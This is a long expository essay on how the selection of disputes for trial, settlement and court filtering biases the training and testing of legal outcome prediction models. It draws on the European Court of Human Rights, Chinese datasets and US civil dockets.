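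The simplest explanation is that the cases courts decide are a fair sample of the rest. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* describes a model in which this could happen. Both sides know the plaintiff's chance of winning and disagree only about the size of the award. Each expects a trial to cost 10% of the award it has in mind. If the plaintiff's chance is 29%, they go to trial only when the plaintiff's estimate of the award is more than about twice the defendant's. If people misjudge a $10,000 claim and a $1 million claim by the same proportion, both are equally likely to reach court.

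Comparing amounts in this way can rule out some theories. Under Reinganum and Wilde's signaling model, the New York awards would imply an average settlement of $2. The comparison would probably also have revealed selection like that in the malpractice files. In those files, winning plaintiffs received an average of $799,365 at trial, but plaintiffs won only 21% of verdicts by that count, so the expected award was about $167,000. The average payment outside court was $462,099, nearly three times as much.

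But the comparison can miss selection on the strength of claims, which matters most for a model that predicts who will win. Suppose plaintiffs would win 60% of the settled cases at trial and receive $150,000 per win, but win 30% of the tried cases and receive $300,000 per win. The expected award is $90,000 in both groups. A model trained on the tried cases would predict a 30% chance of winning in the settled ones, half the true rate, and the average amounts would not reveal the error.

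A settlement amount is also a poor guide to the strength of a claim, because it depends partly on bargaining. Helland and colleagues prove this in showing that a more general screening model can fit the New York data. For example, a claim might be worth $100,000 if the plaintiff wins, with trial costs of $14,000 for each side. A plaintiff who knows she has a 43% chance of winning will accept an offer of $29,000, because a trial would bring her the same amount on average. A defendant who knows that the plaintiff has only a 15% chance will pay a demand for $29,000, because a trial would cost him the same amount on average. Both cases settle for $29,000, although the first plaintiff is almost three times as likely to win as the second.

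The match between the averages is also less precise than it looks. Awards vary so much that the average of the 3,849 adjudicated cases has a margin of error of about $20,000 either way. When Helland and colleagues removed the largest amounts, the two averages moved closer together or further apart depending on how many they removed. They also left out the 13% of claims that clients abandoned, because the standard models do not predict many settlements of zero. Counting those claims as settlements of zero would lower the average settlement to about $77,000.

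Helland and colleagues conclude that the New York data are consistent with all of the standard theories once the theories are made general enough. They suggest that the model without selection may be the most plausible because it needs the fewest assumptions. If that model is right, a predictor trained on New York judgments would also learn the correct win rate for settled claims. The evidence from the malpractice files and the English juries makes it hard to assume the same elsewhere.

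By contrast, according to Klerman and Lee, Leandra Lederman's study of the US Tax Court, *Which Cases Go to Trial?* (1999), found that disputes over larger sums were more likely to go to trial. Lederman could compare recorded features of settled and tried cases, such as the amount at stake, but she had no judgments for the settled ones. A predictor trained on the tried cases would have too many large tax disputes in its training data. If only the amount at stake affected selection, researchers could correct for this by weighting, because the amount is on record for both groups.

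### Tests that use only the tried cases

Most researchers have no information about the settled cases, so they must look for signs of selection in the tried ones. Many check whether plaintiffs win half of trials, and nearly all find that plaintiffs do not. That result proves little about selection when stakes are unequal or trials are common.

Waldfogel examined win rates and trial rates together in a 1995 article. Where only about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials, but the win rate was often far from half where trials were more common. Klerman and Lee take this as evidence for the fifty-percent limit hypothesis, because a low trial rate suggests that the parties forecast accurately. The evidence is only suggestive, since other theories are also consistent with almost any combination of trial rates and win rates.

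If Waldfogel's reading is right, a predictor will do worst on the kinds of dispute that seldom reach trial, because it will learn that plaintiffs win about half of them, whatever the claims are like, as in the earlier example of the speeding vans. A predictor could also mistake differences in trial rates between two areas of law for differences in the law itself.

Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's 1995 study found that the plaintiff win rate in discrimination suits fell during recessions, which is evidence against the no inferences hypothesis. A predictor trained on trials from good years would therefore overestimate plaintiffs' chances in suits brought in a recession. Retraining it on recession trials would only partly correct this if selection shrank the change in the win rate, as it did in the van example.

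The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. In *Explaining Deviations from the Fifty-Percent Rule* (1996), Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller compared win rates across many types of case. Klerman and Lee report that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower where defendants had more at stake, as the asymmetric stakes hypothesis predicts, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Researchers rarely know the stakes in an individual case, so they must assume them for a whole category, such as malpractice. Several other factors, including unequal information and disputes about the size of the damages, also helped explain the win rates.

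A model trained on verdicts from such a category would learn that its plaintiffs usually lose, partly because defendants who fear for their reputation settle the cases they might lose. The model would therefore undervalue new claims, and an insurer that relied on it might refuse a settlement it should accept.

Yun-chien Chang and William Hubbard's study of Taiwan, where few cases settle, mostly favoured Priest and Klein over the rival theories. Plaintiffs there did not win half of their cases either, but a 50% win rate should not be expected when so few cases settle. A low settlement rate also makes decided cases a much better test set for filed suits. Suppose courts decide 80% of filed cases, the rest settle, and a predictor is right about 80% of the decided ones. Its accuracy on all filed cases must then be between 64% and 84%, however accurate it is on the settled ones. That range is far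 narrower than in the earlier example, where courts tried only a tenth of disputes.

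## The European Court of Human Rights: published judgments as test data

Few cases settle at the European Court of Human Rights, but the court rejects most complaints before they reach a judgment. Its judgments are free to download, so researchers often use them to test outcome predictors. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, counted at least 27 papers that tried to predict its decisions.

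### How the court filters applications

The court hears complaints that one of the 46 member states of the Council of Europe has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Suppose a prisoner believes his cell is so crowded that it amounts to inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention forbids. Before applying to the court, he must try every effective remedy in his own country. If a national court orders the prison to move him, he has no reason to apply. Most applicants have therefore already lost at home, and nobody counts the people who won there.

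If an application form is incomplete, the court's staff close the file. If the complaint looks hopeless or came too late, a single judge can declare it inadmissible without giving reasons. Otherwise the court may "communicate" the case, which means sending the government a summary of the facts and some questions, such as whether a prisoner's cramped cell breached Article 3. The government can then offer a friendly settlement, or make a unilateral declaration, in which it admits the violation and offers redress without the applicant's agreement. The court can also still find the case inadmissible. If none of these ends the case, three or more judges give a judgment.

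The European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) shows how applications ended that year.

| How the application ended | Applications in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff closed the file before it reached a judge | about 8,300 | 18% |
| Inadmissible | 28,589 | 61% |
| Removed from the list for other reasons | 1,725 | 4% |
| Friendly settlement | 1,074 | 2% |
| Unilateral declaration | 174 | 0.4% |
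| Judgment | 7,011 | 15% |

In the same year the court assigned 31,800 new applications to judges and communicated 11,587. These figures do not describe a single group of applications, since many that ended in 2025 had begun years earlier.

The court joins similar complaints, so the 7,011 applications produced only 914 judgments. The court found at least one violation in 816 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*. The base rate of violation findings was therefore 89% among judgments, but at most 15% among all the applications that ended that year.

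The filter also changes from year to year. Of the applications that judges disposed of, 29% ended in a judgment in 2024 and 18% in 2025. The share was 14% in the first ten months of 2026, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics* (2026). Three-judge committees gave judgment on 5,298 high-priority applications against Russia in 2024 and on only 1,100 in 2025. That drop was larger than the fall in the total number of applications decided by judgment, so the lower share in 2025 does not mean that complaints had become weaker.

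Settled lawsuits have no verdict to test a model against. Most of the applications that fail in Strasbourg have a known result, a loss for the applicant, but the court publishes neither the application nor the single judge's decision. Researchers can estimate a rough base rate for all applications, but they cannot test a text-based model on most of them.

### Early predictors and the LexGLUE benchmark

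*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict the court's decisions from text. It used 584 English-language cases on torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. Its model learned which words, phrases and topics tended to accompany a violation, and predicted the outcome correctly in 79% of cases on average.

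They had chosen equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Balancing the set makes accuracy easy to interpret, but it selects the cases a second time, after the court's own selection. Suppose a model is right about 79% of violations and 79% of non-violations. On the 914 judgments of 2025, 816 of which were violation cases, it would be ten points less accurate than always guessing "violation". It would predict no violation in about 171 of the violation cases and 77 of the 98 others, so only 31% of those predictions would be right.

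Aletras and colleagues acknowledged the court's filter and cited Priest and Klein. They found that the facts of a case predicted the decision better than the legal arguments did, and suggested that selection might be one reason. If the cases that reach a judgment are mostly those where the law is unclear, legal arguments will do little to separate winners from losers. That premise is doubtful, at least for the court today. Committees gave 622 of the 914 judgments in 2025, and a committee can rule on the merits only when the court's case law on the point is well established. A violation rate of 89% does not suggest a set of close cases either. Aletras and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that 360 of the 584 cases had no section of legal argument for the model to read.

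*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of seven tests of how well models understand legal English, then made the court's judgments a standard benchmark. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), the data consist of about 11,000 cases from the court's public database, with the test cases dating from 2017 to 2019. From the facts of each case, the model predicts which articles of the Convention the court found the state had violated (task A) and which articles the applicant accused the state of violating (task B). Only task A concerns the outcome, since the applicant knows the accusations from the start.

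Researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over all possible answers, so rare answers count as much as common ones. On task A, the best early model had a macro-F1 of 64.7 out of 100. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (October 2026) reported 65.7 for a model with extra training on German traffic regulations.

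Both scores come from small language models of a kind common around 2020. Newer models have mostly been tested on other versions of the task. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was 88.9% accurate without special legal training, but only on yes-or-no questions and with a sample of about 30. The paper warns that this figure and the macro-F1 scores measure different things.

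Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's second most capable model, on 22 recent freedom of expression cases. It was right in 82% of them with a plain prompt and in 77% with either of two prompts that drew on guidance about how the court reasons, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would also have scored 77%. Raina and colleagues used judgments from April 2025 onwards because models in their early experiments had memorised well-known older cases.

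### The sample and the text are separate problems

These tests have two faults that people often confuse. They include only cases that got past the court's filters, and they give the model a statement of facts that the court wrote when it already knew the result. Collecting every application, including the rejected ones, would fix only the first fault if the model still read the court's final description of each. Using the original complaints, but only from cases that ended in a judgment, would fix only the second. A filtered sample can raise or lower a model's score, as in the earlier examples, while hints about the result in the court's statement of facts normally raise it.

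Aletras and colleagues knew that the court might choose facts to suit its decision. They thought the risk was limited, because the court mostly relies on the facts that national courts have found, and the parties seldom dispute them. Medvedeva and McBride reply that facts emerge during litigation as each side answers the other, and that judges record only those that matter under the rules they apply. A lawyer advising an applicant before the judgment also could not use the court's statement of facts, because it is part of the judgment.

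Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that set out to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them, about 7%, used data that would have been available before the decision. Those 12 papers reported accuracies between 56% and 79%, while some of the others reported 98% or 99%.

### The same cases with earlier text

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, separated the two faults by changing the text and keeping the cases the same. They took cases that the court had communicated to a government and later decided. They trained each model once on the facts in the final judgments and once on the summaries and questions the court had sent to governments, often years earlier. H-BERT, the best model on the 2019 judgments, had a macro-F1 of 0.92 with the later text and 0.64 with the earlier one. Always answering "violation"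 would have scored 0.37, because it never identifies a non-violation. Medvedeva and McBride cite the drop from 0.92 to 0.64 as evidence that most published scores are too high.

| Year of decision | H-BERT's macro-F1, facts from the judgment | H-BERT's macro-F1, summary sent to the government | Best accuracy of any model, from the summary | Accuracy of always guessing "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
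| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 65% | 67% |

The drop in 2019 was unusually large, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 from 2016 to 2018. In 2020 H-BERT did slightly better with the earlier text, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why its score on the judgments had fallen so sharply. None of the models that year was as accurate as always guessing "violation".

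Hints about the result may not explain the whole drop. The summary gives only the applicant's version of events, whereas the judgment also draws on the government's, so a model that reads the judgment has more legitimate information. Length does not seem to matter, since a simpler model scored about as well when Medvedeva and colleagues cut the facts in the judgments to the length of the summaries.

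Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried to measure the hints directly, using 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. The models read short summaries of the judgments. From 5,000 common three-word phrases, a language model picked 200 that seemed to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". A predictor that saw only those 200 phrases had a macro-F1 of 56.07, compared with 62.27 for one that saw all 5,000. Legal experts who read the same summaries scored about 51. When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the predictor, it scored 61.62. They conclude that models use hints but can do nearly as well without them.

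This conclusion depends on the quality of the list of phrases. Two legal reviewers checked a sample of 30 and agreed on 73% of them. The list also includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, so a worker would write it before any hearing. Removing phrases also does not undo the judge's choice of which facts to mention.

### Who is missing from the communicated cases

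Forecasts from communicated cases avoid most of the problem with the text. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that forecasts the court's decisions this way. Each month it trains a new model on earlier cases and tests it on that month's decisions. The paper reports an accuracy of 75%. The later comparison used a smaller dataset and reached the 65% to 68% in the table.

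But a summary exists only if the court has let the application through. If a single judge rejects the prisoner's complaint, it never enters the data. Friendly settlements are also missing, because the comparison included only cases that ended in a judgment or that the court found inadmissible on their merits. Medvedeva and colleagues counted the inadmissible cases as non-violations, which makes their test set broader than one made up only of judgments and helps to explain why violations are less common in it.

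Suppose a model gives the prisoner a 60% chance of winning and is well calibrated for communicated cases. If the court communicates three in ten complaints like his and rejects the rest, his chance when he applies is 0.3 × 60%, or 18%, leaving settlements aside. This correction is simpler than those for settled lawsuits, because a rejected application has a known result. But it requires knowing what share of complaints like his the court communicates, and researchers cannot work that out without seeing the rejected ones.

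The forecast is more useful to a government lawyer who has just received the summary and must decide whether to offer a settlement. But the test set excludes cases that governments settled or ended with a declaration, and there were 1,248 of these in 2025. If governments settle the cases they expect to lose, violations will be more common among the cases the lawyer receives than in the test set.

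### Judgments that courts do not publish

The Strasbourg court puts all its judgments online, but many courts publish only some of theirs, which adds another stage of selection after the decision. The best-known prediction dataset affected by this is CAIL2018, which contains over two million Chinese criminal cases. China accounts for 78 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed, more than any other country.

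China's Supreme People's Court exempts some judgments from publication, including those that involve state secrets or juvenile offenders. Chinese law also requires lighter sentences for juveniles. A model that learned prison terms from the published judgments would therefore probably overestimate the sentence of a 17-year-old. Researchers can allow for this gap because they know the rule behind it. It is harder to allow for judgments that a court fails to upload, since nobody may know how they differ from the published ones.

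Dataset builders also remove cases. Cui, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction*, report that the builders of three related Chinese datasets left out cases with several defendants or several charges to make prediction simpler. A score on the remaining cases does not show how well a model would predict the outcome of a robbery by three people. In CAIL2018, the model predicts the charge, the relevant law and the prison term from the judge's statement of facts, so the text is a problem as well as the sample. The model also never has to predict whether the court will convict.

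### Predicting from the evidence

Some researchers have tried replacing the facts found by the judge with the information the parties have before the decision. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test built from 657 Chinese civil cases. The model reads the plaintiff's claims and a list of both sides' evidence, then predicts whether the court will grant each claim in full, in part or not at all. GPT-4o predicted 50.7% of claims correctly from the evidence and 55.8% from the facts found by the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted 50.8% and 56.4% correctly. Always guessing the most common result, a full grant, would be right for 39% of claims.

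When the models predicted the judge's facts from the evidence before predicting the result, their accuracy rose to 51.5% and 52.6%. The average for four general-purpose models rose by 1.4 points, which closed 38.5% of the accuracy gap between the two kinds of input.

These models scored only about five points lower when they read the evidence, but the test does not fully reproduce the position of someone who has yet to go to court. Liu and colleagues took the lists of evidence from published judgments, so the judge had already summarised the evidence and may have left out details that did not affect the result. They also kept only 657 of their initial 1,000 judgments, because legal experts excluded those that described the evidence too vaguely.

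The mix of cases also affected the scores. The four general-purpose models, when given the evidence, were right on an average of 51.6% of claims in cases where the defendant had submitted none, but 43.6% where both sides had submitted some. Defendants submitted evidence in 59% of the cases. In a country where parties settle most one-sided disputes, that share would probably be higher among decided cases, and the same models would score lower.

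Researchers predicting appeals can use the lower court's decision, which exists before the higher court rules. Medvedeva and McBride describe two such studies with modest results; one reached an F1 of 57% on German tax appeals. They point out that many losers never appeal, so these studies also have a selection effect. The parties' filings would be even better, but they are often hard to obtain outside the United States, where court dockets are public. Watson and colleagues note that the claim and response forms in UK employment cases remain largely inaccessible.

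Medvedeva and McBride consider it most reliable to collect documents while cases are still pending and then wait for the court to decide them. The documents could not contain hints about the result, and a language model could not have memorised it. But this would remove the effect of the court's filtering only if researchers collected applications as they arrived and recorded every outcome, including single-judge rejections and friendly settlements, and this could take years.

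## US civil dockets: counting settlement as an outcome

US court dockets are public, so researchers can read what the parties filed while a lawsuit was still open. Lera and colleagues used these records to test a predictor only on documents that existed before the outcome, and they kept settled lawsuits in the test. These choices remove two of the largest distortions in earlier tests. But a score is harder to interpret when settlement is a possible outcome, especially since court records often don't show that a case settled.

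### A forecast at every filing

The 102,721 cases in the sample contain 835,190 filings and court orders, about eight per case, and the model makes a forecast at each one. The researchers sorted the cases by starting date, trained the model on the earliest 80% and tested it on the latest 20%, which had 20,545 cases and 143,444 documents. This is stricter than a random split, which would let the model train on lawsuits from the same months as the test cases. The model still has a small advantage, because a training case that began just before the cut-off may have ended years after some of the test cases began.

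The model predicted the correct outcome for 61% of the test documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test set, would have been correct for 45%. But choosing settlement as the baseline requires knowing the test set's outcomes in advance, because plaintiff losses are more common than settlements in the full sample.

Much of the model's accuracy comes from predicting settlement. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from settled cases, and 57% of its settlement predictions were right. These figures imply that it predicted settlement for about two-thirds of all documents and was right about only 42% of the documents from cases that ended in a win or a loss.

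The model's confident forecasts were much better. When it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95% of the time. Such forecasts covered about one document in twenty. Some may have been easy because the model's inputs include rulings on motions for summary judgment, so a judge may already have all but decided the case. In others, the defendant may never have responded. Lera and colleagues include the rulings on purpose, since a lawyer would know about them. But the 97% figure does not show that the model can predict who will win on the day a lawsuit begins.

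### What a settlement forecast leaves out

Counting settlement as an outcome gives every lawsuit a result to test predictions against, but it changes what the model predicts. Suppose a model gives a cyclist who is suing a 20% chance of winning, a 25% chance of losing and a 55% chance of settling. She has an offer of $12,000 and wants to know what would happen if she refused it. The 20% figure is not her chance of winning if she refuses, because it allows for the likelihood that she will settle.

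She could leave out the settled cases and divide 20 by 45, which gives 44%. But this is the win rate for cases that did not settle, so it may be too low for her, as in the dashcam example.

The forecast also does not predict the settlement amount. The model treats settlements of $500 and $500,000 as the same outcome. An insurer could use the forecast to estimate how many files will need a trial lawyer, but not to decide how much money to set aside.

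### Long lawsuits count more than short ones

The 61% is a share of documents, so lawsuits with more documents count more toward the score. Suppose a test set has 90 short cases with 4 documents each and 10 long ones with 40 each, and a predictor is right 70% of the time in the short cases and 50% of the time in the long ones. Its average accuracy is 68% per case but 59% per document, because the ten long cases supply 400 of the 760 documents.

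Someone deciding whether to sue needs a predictor's score on the first filing in each case. A lawyer who will check the forecast after every filing may prefer the score per document. Counting documents instead of cases also changes the base rate. Settled lawsuits were 34% of all cases but accounted for 45% of test documents, either because they produce more documents or because the later lawsuits used for testing settled more often.

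### Cases that stay open were hard from the start

Lera and colleagues measure how uncertain a forecast is by its entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread over the outcomes:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

The sum runs over the three outcomes. A forecast that assigns 100% to one outcome has an entropy of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.80, and equal probabilities give the maximum, about 1.10.

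Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for documents filed early in a lawsuit to about 0.88 for those filed late. The rise occurred because late documents come only from long lawsuits, which were already hard to predict at the first filing. The easier lawsuits had left the docket through default, dismissal or settlement. Among lawsuits with the same total number of documents, average entropy stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from early filings to late ones.

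This resembles the selection of close cases that Priest and Klein described, but it happens throughout a lawsuit, not only when the parties choose between settlement and trial. A lawyer whose case has been open for three years should therefore expect less accurate forecasts than the average score suggests, although nobody knows at filing which cases will last that long.

More surprisingly, forecasts did not improve as the record grew. The law may give no clear answer in these cases, the decisive facts may never enter the record, or the model may not use them. The researchers left out exhibits, the documents and other evidence that parties attach to their filings, because they thought exhibits rarely bear on the merits. They also reduced the text of each record to a few numbers. A model that read the contract or the medical report might make more certain forecasts as a case went on.

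### Why settlements peak in the middle

Lera and colleagues found that about a quarter of the documents with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to middling uncertainty and fell to about a third for the most uncertain forecasts. This differs from the pattern expected if parties settle when they agree about the likely result, in which the clearest cases would settle most often.

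They suggest that many clear cases involve no bargaining, because a defendant who is sure to lose may not respond and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. In the most uncertain cases, the parties may disagree too much to settle. In cases between these extremes, both sides face a real risk of losing, which gives them a reason to compromise.

However, the researchers acknowledge that part of the pattern follows from how entropy works. Entropy is highest only when the model gives each outcome a one-third chance. If the model is well calibrated, a third of those cases will settle, however litigants behave. At the low-entropy end, the model is rarely almost certain of a settlement, so its most certain forecasts are mostly of wins and losses. The settlement share is therefore low at both ends, and since 45% of all test documents come from settled cases, it must be above 45% somewhere in between.

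Lera and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model and a different measure of uncertainty, one minus the highest of the three probabilities. But that measure also reaches its maximum only when all three outcomes are equally likely, so it has the same problem.

They propose a better measure for future work, the uncertainty between a win and a loss with settlement left out. It can rank cases differently:

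| Forecast | Win | Loss | Settlement | Entropy | Chance of a win if settlement is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.64 | 50% |
| Case B | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.86 | 90% |

Case A is more predictable by entropy, but its plaintiff would have an even chance of winning in court, while the plaintiff in case B would probably win. Priest and Klein's theory is about uncertainty over the result in court, so the plaintiff's chance of winning there would be a fairer test of the theory than entropy.

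The same problem affects the finding that tort cases are the most predictable. A tort case that will almost certainly settle counts as predictable, even if nobody can tell who would win at trial. Waldfogel had inferred from trial and win rates that tort cases were more uncertain than contract and property cases. Lera and colleagues point out that Waldfogel studied the parties' uncertainty in cases that reached trial, whereas their own forecasts cover all filed cases.

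### Lawsuits that are missing or mislabelled

The sample contains only filed lawsuits with a recorded ending. It leaves out disputes that ended before anyone sued, which were almost half of the claims in the New York data. It also leaves out lawsuits that were still open. This matters most for the test set, whose cases began latest. Suppose 70 of 100 recent lawsuits have ended, and a predictor is right about 65% of them but would be right about only 45% of the 30 still open. Its measured accuracy is 65%, but its accuracy on all 100 would be 59%. The test cases had fewer documents on average than the training cases (7.0 against 8.4), which is consistent with the longest recent lawsuits being missing, though there may be other reasons.

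A language model read each document and recorded whether it ended the case and who had won. The researchers kept a case only if at least 60% of the documents that ended it agreed on the outcome. They would drop a lawsuit with two final documents, one recording a settlement and the other a judgment. Such disagreement is probably most common in cases with several defendants, which are also hard for a lawyer to forecast.

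Settlements that the record does not mention are a bigger problem. If the cyclist accepts $12,000, her lawyer may simply file a notice that she is withdrawing the suit for good. Lera and colleagues count this as a loss because the record doesn't distinguish it from other dismissals. They say this is why their settlement share is 34%, compared with the usual estimate of about two-thirds. If the true share in their sample were 50%, 16 of the 44 percentage points they count as losses would be settlements.

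A forecast that the plaintiff will lose may therefore match the court record but be wrong for a litigation funder, who would have received part of the $12,000. These labeling errors may lower measured accuracy, because similar settlements get different labels. They could also raise it if settlements in certain courts or with certain insurers usually go unrecorded, since the model could then learn those filing habits.

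Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, call secret settlements and unexplained withdrawals a core challenge for outcome prediction. Vacek, Teo and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Analytics*, used language processing to extract outcomes from millions of federal dockets, but software cannot extract payments that were never recorded. *Conflict Analytics* argues that models need data on negotiated outcomes as well as court decisions. Large law firms and insurers have such data for their own cases, but Engstrom and Gelbach expect them to be reluctant to share it.

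### Older tests that chose cases differently

Before Lera and colleagues, researchers usually tested predictors on a narrower group of lawsuits. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints from American class actions. Their models used only text written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, which contained no hints from a judge. The models predicted about 63% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common outcome.

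The labels were less realistic than the text. Semo and colleagues counted a settlement as a win for the plaintiff and an uncontested dismissal as a loss. These two endings made up 91% of the cases, and only 58 plaintiffs won in any other way. The models were therefore mostly predicting whether a lawsuit would end in a settlement or an uncontested dismissal, rather than what a court would decide. Some of the uncontested dismissals may have followed a private payment to the plaintiff.

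Legal experts (company employees and final-year law students) read 200 of the complaints and correctly predicted the outcomes of 53%, compared with 63% for a model. But this is weak evidence that models forecast court decisions better than lawyers, because courts had decided so few of the cases. Semo and colleagues also split the cases at random, so the test could not show how well a model trained on earlier lawsuits would predict later ones.

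Lahav and Siegelman (2019) used another method in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, their study of federal plaintiff win rates. They left out every case that ended without a judgment for either side. The table shows how the three methods would count the same 100 imaginary lawsuits.

| How the lawsuit ended | Number | Three-outcome forecasts | Class-action test | Federal win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
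| Judgment for the plaintiff | 5 | Win | Win | Win |
| Judgment for the defendant | 15 | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Settlement on the record | 40 | Settlement | Win | Left out |
| Withdrawal without a stated reason | 40 | Loss | Loss | Left out |
| Plaintiff win rate | | 5% | 45% | 25% |

Other researchers avoided having to classify settlements by predicting a judge's ruling on a motion, which is a definite result even if the parties later settle. McConnell, Zhu and colleagues did this for civil lawsuits in general in *Case-level prediction of motion outcomes in civil litigation* (2021). In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2021), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues tried to predict summary judgment rulings in 444 federal employment cases from features of the lawyers' briefs, such as sentence length and words like "obviously".

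A judge rules only on motions that a party files and does not withdraw. Suppose defendants ask for dismissal in 40 of 100 lawsuits, 10 of those lawsuits settle before a ruling, and judges grant half of the other 30 requests. A defendant in one of the 60 lawsuits with no request should not expect a 50% chance of dismissal, because most of those defendants probably had weak grounds for asking.

A plaintiff who defeats a motion to dismiss has not yet won the case. Suppose courts grant 15 of 30 motions to dismiss, ending those cases, and 14 of the 15 remaining plaintiffs settle while the other wins at trial. Plaintiffs then win one of 16 final judgments, or 6%, although they defeated half of the motions.

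Companies sell forecasts of motion rulings. According to LawNext's *Legal analytics platform Pre Dicta expands its judicial modeling* (2025), one service lets a lawyer see how Republican judges rule on motions to dismiss when a solo lawyer sues a very large company represented by a leading firm. Any pattern in these rulings may come partly from which lawsuits such companies choose to settle, as well as from the judges' views.

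### When the base rate changes

A model trained on old cases can also fail because the frequency of outcomes changes. Lahav and Siegelman found that plaintiffs won about 70% of adjudicated federal civil cases in 1985 but only about 30% ten years later. The accuracy of always guessing a plaintiff win would have fallen from about 70% to about 30%.

Much of the fall in the win rate came from a change in the mix of cases. In 1985, more than a quarter of adjudicated cases were suits by the government to recover overpaid veterans' benefits. The government almost always won these suits, and they had practically vanished by 1994. To separate this change from a fall in win rates within each kind of case, Lahav and Siegelman used an index that weights each kind by the square root of the product of its old and new case counts.

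For example, suppose courts once decided 400 benefit suits, all won by the government, and 600 other suits, of which plaintiffs won half. The overall win rate was 70%. Later there are 4 benefit suits, and plaintiffs win 40% of the 600 others, so the overall rate is about 40%. The weights are √(400 × 4) = 40 for benefit suits and 600 for the others:

Index = (40 × 1 + 600 × 0.4) / (40 × 1 + 600 × 0.5) = 280/340 = 0.82

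The index has fallen by 18%, or about 12 points from a starting rate of 70%. The other 17 or so points come from the change in case types. In the real data, the index fell by about 20%, or 14 points, so Lahav and Siegelman attributed about 60% of the total fall in the rate to the change in case types and could not explain the remaining 40%.

A model that uses case type as an input would handle the loss of the benefit suits, and weighting could correct its old test score. Neither the input nor the weighting would help with the fall in win rates within each type. In the example, the model would still give plaintiffs in the other suits a 50% chance, although they now win 40% of the time.

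Selection might explain the remaining fall in plaintiffs' win rate, but the timing fits poorly. If defendants had become better at recognising strong claims and settling them, plaintiffs would have lost more of the cases that courts decided. In most types of case, plaintiffs did win less often in periods when courts decided a smaller share of lawsuits, as this theory predicts. But that share fell fairly steadily from 1980 to 2016, while most of the fall in the win rate came between 1985 and 1995. Lahav and Siegelman also doubt that plaintiffs were simply filing weaker claims, because lawyers would probably have become more selective well within ten years.

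Lera and colleagues split their data, which begin in 1996, by date, so the test score reflects some changes of this kind. Differences between places also affect accuracy, which was 54% instead of 61% when the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

### When litigants act on the forecast

Two sides who share a predictor should settle more often, as in the earlier example where the trial rate fell. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans (2024) models how this could happen when a company sells a perfect forecast of a trial's result. Suppose the cyclist would be awarded $100,000 if she won, a trial costs each side $15,000, and settling costs nothing. She thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, and the van's owner thinks she has a 30% chance. Their estimates of her expected award differ by $40,000, which is more than the $30,000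 they would save together by settling, so they go to trial.

Now suppose the cyclist buys the forecast and the owner knows it. If it predicts that she will win, she shows it to the owner, who pays her $100,000. If it predicts that she will lose, she doesn't show it, but the owner can guess why and refuses to pay, so she drops the claim. Neither case goes to trial, and the same is true if the owner buys the forecast. Gans shows that one side will buy it if, among other conditions, the two sides' trial costs differ enough for the seller to prefer a single buyer. If the two sides had agreed about her chances from the start, they would have settled without it.

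Lera and colleagues could forecast a win or a loss with near certainty for only one document in twenty, and extra information improved their forecasts mainly in cases that were already fairly clear. Forecasts may therefore help settle few of the disputes in which the two sides disagree most.

The effect also depends on who can predict outcomes. Lahav and Siegelman note that if both sides predicted results better, courts might decide fewer cases without any change in the win rate. If only insurers had good predictors, they would be the better-informed side, so plaintiffs would win fewer of the decided cases, and a public model trained on those cases would undervalue new claims. Engstrom and Gelbach's point about private data makes this second scenario realistic.

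Unrecorded settlements could make the problem worse each time researchers retrain a model. Suppose plaintiffs would win 90% of a group of strong claims at trial, and the researchers count unexplained withdrawals as losses. The table shows 100 such claims before and after both sides start using forecasts.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements on the record | 40 | 60 |
| Settlements recorded only as withdrawals | 20 | 30 |
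| Plaintiff wins in court | 36 | 9 |
| Plaintiff losses in court | 4 | 1 |
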